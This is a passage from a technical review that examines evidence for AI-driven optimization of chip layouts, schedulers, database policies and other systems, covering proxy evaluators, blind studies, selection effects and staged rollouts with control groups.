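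*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports production results only for NILAS. It also describes LAVA, a more radical scheduler that puts short-lived VMs on hosts with long-lived ones. In simulation, LAVA increased the share of empty hosts by about 0.4 percentage points more than NILAS. That advantage is much smaller than the possible 2-point difference between simulation and production for NILAS. The same simulator scored both schedulers, so much of its error may cancel in the comparison, but only a production test could confirm that LAVA is better.

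### AlphaChip's blind study

Google also reports using AlphaChip for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it uses to train and run neural networks. In May 2020, Goldie and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final metrics without knowing which method had produced each one. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings and ties before the methods were revealed.

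| Opponent | AlphaChip better | Opponent better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial placer | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Second commercial placer | 15 | 1 | 4 |

If AlphaChip and the first placer were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. For 15 to 1, the figure is about 0.05%. These calculations leave out ties and treat the blocks as independent, although one placer may do better across blocks from the same family of chips.

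AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial placers. Goldie and colleagues do not give a score for AlphaChip against the experts alone. They say standard license agreements prohibit public comparisons with commercial placers, which would explain why they do not name the products.

The blind procedure is a strength because engineers could not favor AlphaChip out of loyalty to a Google project. It also used final metrics, rather than the proxy cost, to rank the layouts. However, the rankings do not show how large the differences were, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the TPU blocks. Human experts and a commercial placer did better than AlphaChip in the San Diego group's replications, but those used other circuits and later software, so both sets of results could be correct.

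### Layouts in manufactured chips

Goldie and colleagues report 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e (August 2020), 15 in TPU v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). The dates are when each chip "taped out", meaning its finished design was sent to be manufactured. Goldie and colleagues also say that AlphaChip's share of the blocks and its lead over human experts grew with each generation. By March 2024, Google had also adopted seven AlphaChip layouts for Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centers.

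Markov suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues reject this as absurd, since TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and matter far more to Google than a paper. They add that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics.

Their argument is convincing but limited. The engineers had good reason to reject poor layouts and probably had detailed measurements of each one. Continued use is stronger evidence than the first tape-out because the team had more experience with AlphaChip's layouts by the later generations. But adoption doesn't require a layout to be better than a human one, since a layout of equal quality would also be worth using if it saved engineers several weeks of work.

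### Why adoption cannot validate the proxy cost

AlphaChip uses the proxy cost to help produce a layout, but the layout goes into a chip only if engineers approve it based on slower, more accurate measurements. Successful adoption could be due mostly to those later checks.

Suppose the proxy cost contained no information about layout quality, and AlphaChip's layouts were on average as good as human ones. If engineers measured four AlphaChip layouts of a block with the commercial tool and compared the best of them with a single human layout, the AlphaChip layout would win 80% of the time, because each of the five layouts would be equally likely to be the best. The engineers would be right to adopt the winner, but an AlphaChip win would not be evidence that the proxy cost predicts layout quality.

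Google has not published how many AlphaChip layouts its engineers measured for each block, so this example does not show that the real proxy is useless. To test the proxy, researchers would need the proxy cost and final metrics of every layout the engineers considered, including the rejected ones. They could then calculate Kendall's tau for each block, as the San Diego group did for Ariane. The test should also include some layouts with a high proxy cost, because human layouts on the larger San Diego circuits performed well despite poor scores.

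Google manufactures only one layout of each block, so it can measure how well the finished chip works but not how well it would have worked with a rejected layout. Scheduling rules are easier to compare, because engineers can run the old and new rules at the same time on different machines in a data center.

The same problem applies to many uses of AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's user guide *Quantify the optimization target* explains that many deployments use a measurement that takes few resources to drive the search and one that takes more to confirm the winners. Such a deployment can succeed even if the first measurement was only good enough to produce a few candidates worth checking.

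### The TPU circuit change

AlphaEvolve has also changed part of a TPU's circuit design. Engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog, which a synthesis tool turns into logic gates. Novikov and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit that helps multiply matrices, without changing what it computes. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily.

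AlphaEvolve found a small circuit rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit was still correct, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

In an invented example of such a change, Verilog code reserves 12 bits for the sum of two 8-bit numbers. The sum never needs more than 9 bits, so the top three are always zero, and a rewrite can remove them along with the gates that handle them. But a synthesis tool may detect that these bits never change and remove the same gates itself.

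Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same improvement as AlphaEvolve, so its rewrite probably had almost no effect on the manufactured chip's area or power. The rewrite may still have helped engineers by making the source code simpler or early estimates more accurate.

The proxy gap in this case can arise even when the evaluator is accurate. The rewritten code may need less area at an early stage, but that gain would disappear if a later tool made the same improvement to the old code. To avoid this, engineers need to run both versions through the rest of the design process before comparing them.

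The May 2025 announcement mentions the rewrite and its inclusion in a TPU but not the synthesis tools. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that AlphaEvolve had made the chip smaller or more efficient.

### Updates since the first reports

Google Cloud repeated the 0.7% figure in December 2025. The May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues does not repeat or revise it, so there is no public evidence on whether the gain has lasted as workloads and machines have changed. Google may have replaced the rule since then.

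The update describes a wider role in chip design, where Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimize its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon. This sounds different from the simple removal of unnecessary bits, but the update does not identify the circuit, give the savings in area or power, or indicate whether synthesis tools would have found the design.

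Novikov and colleagues also report a 20% reduction in write amplification for Spanner, Google's distributed database. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage divided by the amount users asked it to write. Spanner raises this ratio when it periodically rewrites stored data to keep it organized, and AlphaEvolve improved the rules for this rewriting.

Engineers can measure write amplification directly on working machines, so the 20% figure could be strong evidence of a deployed gain. But the update does not specify whether it comes from production or a test, or how it varies between workloads. In another project, AlphaEvolve took two days to design rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months, but the update does not report how well the new rules perform.

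## Trials of evaluators corrected by the real system

Production reports arrive after a search has ended, too late to improve the evaluator that guided it. Some newer search systems test a few candidates during the search, either on the real system or on a slower, more accurate simulator, and use the results to correct the evaluator.

### A simulator of PostgreSQL's buffer cache

Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, tried using the real system to correct an evaluator for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Testing one change to PostgreSQL's code requires recompiling the program (3 minutes), loading a benchmark database (30 minutes) and running the queries (30 minutes). At over an hour per candidate, a search with hundreds of candidates would take weeks.

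Their first target was the buffer cache, the memory where PostgreSQL keeps copies of pages from disk. When the cache is full, an eviction policy decides which page to drop. PostgreSQL's own policy, Clock, drops pages that queries have not used recently. This works badly when a query reads through a whole table, because Clock keeps the pages the query has just read, which may not be needed again. A better published policy, PBM-Sampling, tracks how far each query has read through its table. It examines a random sample of pages and drops the one that queries will need last.

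A coding assistant wrote the first simulator from PostgreSQL's buffer-cache code, with Clock as the only example policy. The simulator closely copied that code's data structures, but these don't include how far each query has read, which PostgreSQL records elsewhere. Policies in the simulator therefore lacked the information that PBM-Sampling relies on, and the search got stuck on weaker ideas. A simulator can fail in this way even if it correctly scores every policy it can run.

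Looser versions had the opposite problem. They allowed unrealistic policies, such as ones that scan the entire cache to choose a page.

Cheng and colleagues then added an outer loop that revises the simulator:

1. A language model writes new variants of the simulator, with PostgreSQL's code and three existing eviction policies as context.
2. A search of 50 rounds looks for good policies in the simulated cache.
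3. The framework implements the best policies in PostgreSQL, checks them with unit tests and measures their performance.
4. The measurements rank the simulator variants and guide the next revision.

The loop ran five times. The final simulator tracks the progress of table scans, and it also models the small buffers PostgreSQL reserves for large scans and the background process that saves modified pages to disk.

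The scoring rule also changed, from the hit rate (the share of requests that find their page in the cache) to the time spent waiting for the disk. Cheng and colleagues put a sequential read at about 20 microseconds and writing a modified page at about 200. Suppose policy A misses 10 of 100 requests and drops only unmodified pages, while policy B misses 8 but drops a modified page in four of them. If all the reads are sequential, A waits 200 microseconds (10 × 20) and B waits 960 (8 × 20 + 4 × 200), even though B has the higher hit rate.

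In PostgreSQL, the best evolved policy had a hit rate up to 19.8% higher than the best existing policy, and read and wrote up to 11.4% less data. Both figures could come from the same test. If the hit rate rose from about 37% to 44%, for example, misses would fall from 63% to 56% of requests, a drop of about 11%.

These results show that the final policy works on this benchmark, but not how much the revised simulator contributed. Cheng and colleagues do not report the gains that either simulator predicted, or how policies from the first simulator performed in PostgreSQL, so readers cannot calculate the proxy gap before or after the revision. The search also started from PBM-Sampling, which already contained the main idea that the first simulator excluded. A fairer test would start the search from the same policy with each simulator and allow the same number of PostgreSQL runs.

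The final test used all the queries of a standard benchmark, TPC-H, including the subset that had guided the search, so it was not fully held out either. Running the real database removes the simulator's errors, but the benchmark queries are still a proxy for the queries users will run.

### Estimated cost and measured time

The second PostgreSQL problem was to choose indexes, sorted structures that let a database find rows without reading a whole table. Indexes take up space, so an index advisor has to pick a set that fits within a storage limit. Most advisors use the database's estimate of how much work each query would need.

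On TPC-H, that estimate ranked two index advisors in the wrong order. It predicted that DB2Advis's indexes would save 49.7% of the work and Extend's 42.6%, but the queries ran 7.8% slower with DB2Advis's indexes than with Extend's. The estimate assumes every page must be read from disk, although many are already in memory, and it often misjudges how many rows a query will match.

The outer loop tried several mixtures of estimated cost and measured time before settling on measured time alone. At first this score was too noisy, because repeated runs of the same setup differed more than the competing advisors differed from one another. Taking medians did not fix this. The final procedure warms up the cache and times each query by itself, always in the same order.

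The search used only the TPC-DS benchmark. On TPC-DS, the resulting advisor made queries 6.3% faster than Extend did, even though its savings by the database's estimate were about 9 percentage points lower than Extend's. On TPC-H, a benchmark the search had not used, the gain over Extend was 5.8%.

Both gains are probably larger than a user would see on a full workload. Cheng and colleagues left out eight long-running queries that indexes hardly help, and including them would reduce the percentage saved. The final tests also warmed up each query, as the search had, but queries on a busy database push one another's pages out of memory.

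A third experiment, on rewriting queries into faster equivalent forms, measured candidates directly in PostgreSQL. The outer loop chose which queries and rewriting rules to test next. Average query time on TPC-H fell from 47.6 to 8.8 seconds, but the median fell only from 5.5 to 4.8, so a few very slow queries account for most of the gain. The held-out queries differed from the training queries only in constants, such as dates, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of queries.

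### Janus and its rewritten proxies

In the PostgreSQL work, language models improved a simulator or a measurement procedure. In *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes many small proxy programs and replaces them as accurate results arrive.

Data on a fluorescent protein illustrate the danger of a fixed proxy. A model trained on variants close to the natural protein guided a search for brighter ones. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. PPAPlace's timing network had the same weakness on layouts unlike its training data.

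Janus works as follows:

1. A language model revises an existing program to produce a new candidate.
2. Several proxy programs score the candidate, which then joins a waiting list.
3. At regular intervals, Janus sends one candidate to the expensive evaluator. It favors candidates with high predicted scores, but also those on which the proxies are uncertain or that differ from earlier programs.
4. The result goes into an archive. Only candidates that pass this evaluation can become parents of new ones or count as the best so far.
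5. From time to time, the language model writes a new proxy. Janus fits the proxy's adjustable numbers to the archive and checks how well it identifies the best programs there.

Each proxy also gains or loses influence depending on how well its recommendations turn out for similar candidates. Janus occasionally sends a candidate to the expensive evaluator without ranking it first. Otherwise, the archive would contain few designs that the proxies had wrongly rejected.

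Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a matched search that sent every candidate to the expensive evaluator. For each of five problems, they counted the expensive evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the matched search's final improvement.

| Problem | Search without proxies | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 | 55% |
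| Splitting two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction was 59%, and Janus had the better final result on all five problems. Each method had only three runs per problem, so the individual percentages are uncertain.

Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per expensive evaluation as the other search. Because it needed fewer evaluations, it used roughly 0.4 to 3.8 times as many tokens in total to reach the target, assuming steady use throughout. Using more tokens per evaluation to reduce the number of evaluations is worthwhile when an evaluation takes hours, but not when it takes a second.

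### Proxies from a formula or from a statistical model

The usual way to run fewer evaluations is to fit a statistical model to past results and use it as a proxy. Liu and colleagues tested a common choice, a Gaussian process, which predicts that similar candidates will have similar scores. It judged similarity from a numerical summary of each program's code. On four of the five problems, it did worse than using no proxy. Changing one number in a program can greatly alter what the program does while barely changing such a summary.

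A language model can build knowledge of the subject into a proxy it writes. In a smaller test, proxies learned from the same 12 simulations to predict how many computers can send data to one receiver at once before the network starts dropping packets. On eight new network settings, the language model's formula was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of tested sender counts, while the best of five statistical models was off by about 2.1 steps. Congestion in this task depends on a capacity limit that a formula can include from the start, so the advantage may be smaller where the mechanism is unknown.

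Rewriting the proxies during the search also helped. Without rewriting, the final improvement over the starting program fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network queue and from 656% to 430% on the light splitter. When Janus chose proxies by their rank correlation over the whole archive, instead of mainly by how well they identified the best programs, the improvement was 5.8% on the queue and 405% on the splitter. This supports the view that ranking errors among the best designs matter most. The full version's result on the light splitter was uncertain by about 120 percentage points.

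The compute-intensive evaluators in these experiments were all simulators. The battery evaluator simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and predicts the battery's lifetime from them. Liu and colleagues note that charging a physical cell 100 times takes about four days. Their results show that Janus can run a detailed simulator less often, but not that the winning programs would work as well on real batteries or networks.

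### Twenty real trials after 1,000 cheap scores

The normal model of selection shows how much a few accurate trials can improve the choice of design. Suppose, as before, that true values and the evaluator's errors each have a variance of 1. Errors in real trials have a variance of 0.25, and all errors are independent. Engineers score 1,000 designs with the evaluator, run real trials of the top 20, and keep the design with the best trial result.

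| Procedure | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cheap scores alone | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 real trials of random designs | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 cheap scores, then 20 real trials | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 real trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Choosing the 20 designs with the highest evaluator scores raises the average true value of the group to about 1.7, and testing those 20 in real trials then identifies the best one. This works about as well as running 1,000 real trials. If each trial takes an hour, testing takes 20 hours instead of six weeks.

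Some selection effect remains. A second trial of the winner would average 2.9 instead of 3.4, so engineers should quote the second trial's result rather than the one used to select the design.

Real trials also protect against rare scoring bugs. A design selected because of a bug would do badly in its trial and take up only one of the 20 places.

The example depends on the two kinds of error being independent. If the trial and the evaluator use the same unrepresentative workload, the trial will reproduce part of the evaluator's error. The evaluator's score must also help predict the goal. If it were as uninformative about timing as AlphaChip's proxy cost, the second stage would amount to little more than 20 trials of random designs.

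### The cost of a more accurate score

Engineers can also spend their budget on making every evaluator score more accurate, but a fixed budget then covers fewer rounds of search. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in searches for radio-receiver software. Their evaluator simulates many random transmissions and counts the errors, and they report that this step is typically the bottleneck of the search.

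If a receiver fails to decode 1% of data blocks, measuring that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 simulated blocks. Halving the standard error takes four times as many. A better receiver requires more blocks because its errors are rarer. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a standard error of a tenth of the rate would take almost 100,000 blocks.

One of Aït Aoudia and colleagues' searches was for an equalizer, the part of a receiver that undoes signal distortion. The search ran for 60 rounds but reached its lowest error score by round nine. The later rounds mainly found faster programs. A shorter search with a more accurate evaluator might therefore have found an equally accurate equalizer, though probably a slower one.

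To check for overfitting in a second search, the researchers tested the chosen receiver on two radio transmission models that the search had not used, one with a direct path between transmitter and receiver and one without. Both tests kept the same range of user speeds and typical spread of signal delays, so they show whether the receiver works with a different pattern of echoes, but not whether it works for a fast-moving user.

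### Which validation advice has evidence

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues give practical advice on evaluating evolved systems code. Much of it comes from experience with ten case studies. A post published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, also presents its early advice as lessons from many experiments. Ablations, experiments that change one part of the method and keep the rest the same, support only some of the advice.

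| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test on diverse workloads | An ablation that does not clearly support it |
| Keep a separate validation set | Experience |
| Penalize long programs, to discourage hard-coded solutions | Experience |
| Give the search moderately detailed feedback | An ablation on one problem |
| Score noisy candidates by the median of several runs | Experience |

The first ablation concerns a rule for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. Cheng and colleagues say that testing on a single pattern of machine availability made the evolved rule worse on new workloads, and that diverse tests reduced the problem. But the appendix they cite instead compares results from 3% of the training data with results from all of it. The evolved rule and two older ones ranked in the same order in both cases. Diverse testing is still sensible, given how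 badly evolved bin-packing rules did on new item sizes, but this experiment adds little support for it.

The feedback ablation used the same job-scheduling problem. When the search received only an overall score, the evolved rule cut costs by 7.7%. Adding details of the five worst cases raised the saving to 13.0%, but a breakdown of every case gave only 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this smaller saving to overfitting, since detailed feedback makes it easier to tailor a rule to particular cases.

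The selection effect is reason enough to keep a separate validation set, but the set becomes less useful with repeated use. If engineers check 50 candidates on the same validation set and keep the best, they have made the set part of the search, and it no longer provides an independent check on the chosen design.

The penalty for long programs is less well justified. It would discourage a program that stores an answer for every test case, but a rule can also overfit through one or two fixed thresholds, which add very little code.

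Cheng and colleagues also propose a chain of evaluators that starts with a simple cost formula, continues through more detailed simulators and ends with tests on the real system. They list this as future work and have not compared it with using one evaluator alone.

### Staged rollout with a control group

For software, the last evaluator can be a staged rollout. Engineers deploy the new design to perhaps 1% of machines, then 10%, then half, and stop if something goes wrong. Starting small limits the damage from a bad design, and the later stages include enough machines to measure a small gain.

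The remaining machines keep the old design and serve as a concurrent control group, as half of the hosts did in some of Google's NILAS tests. Suppose average response time falls from 100 to 96 milliseconds on machines with a new scheduling rule. If it also falls from 100 to 98 on the control machines over the same week, perhaps because demand was lower, the rule accounts for only 2 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond reduction. Engineers should assign machines to the groups at random so that the new rule doesn't end up on the newer hardware.

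The two groups of machines must also not affect each other. If both draw jobs from one queue and the machines using the new rule take the easy ones, the control machines are left with the hard ones, and the new rule looks better than it would if every machine used it. Assigning whole data centers to one rule or the other reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

A rollout can miss rare failures. If a new routine fails once in a million jobs, a stage that covers 100,000 jobs has a 90% chance of showing no failure. Engineers would need to run about three million jobs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Tests aimed at unusual inputs, or a proof of correctness, protect better against such faults.

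Other effects take too long to appear during a trial. A new scheduling rule places only new jobs, so jobs that run for months stay where the old rule put them. Users may also change what they submit once the rule is in general use. To measure these effects, engineers can keep a small control group on the old rule for months after launch, which would also show whether the gain shrinks as the workload changes.

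Going back to the old version does not always undo the harm. For example, it stops a faulty storage program from damaging more data but does not restore data the program has already deleted.

Chips are the extreme case because engineers cannot move a memory block once a chip is made. They can test a small first batch before full production, and they can sometimes work around a faulty circuit in software or switch it off. But if a layout turns out to be too slow, they have to run the chip at a lower speed or pay for a new version. Measurements made before manufacture therefore have to be much more reliable than those made before deploying a scheduling rule.
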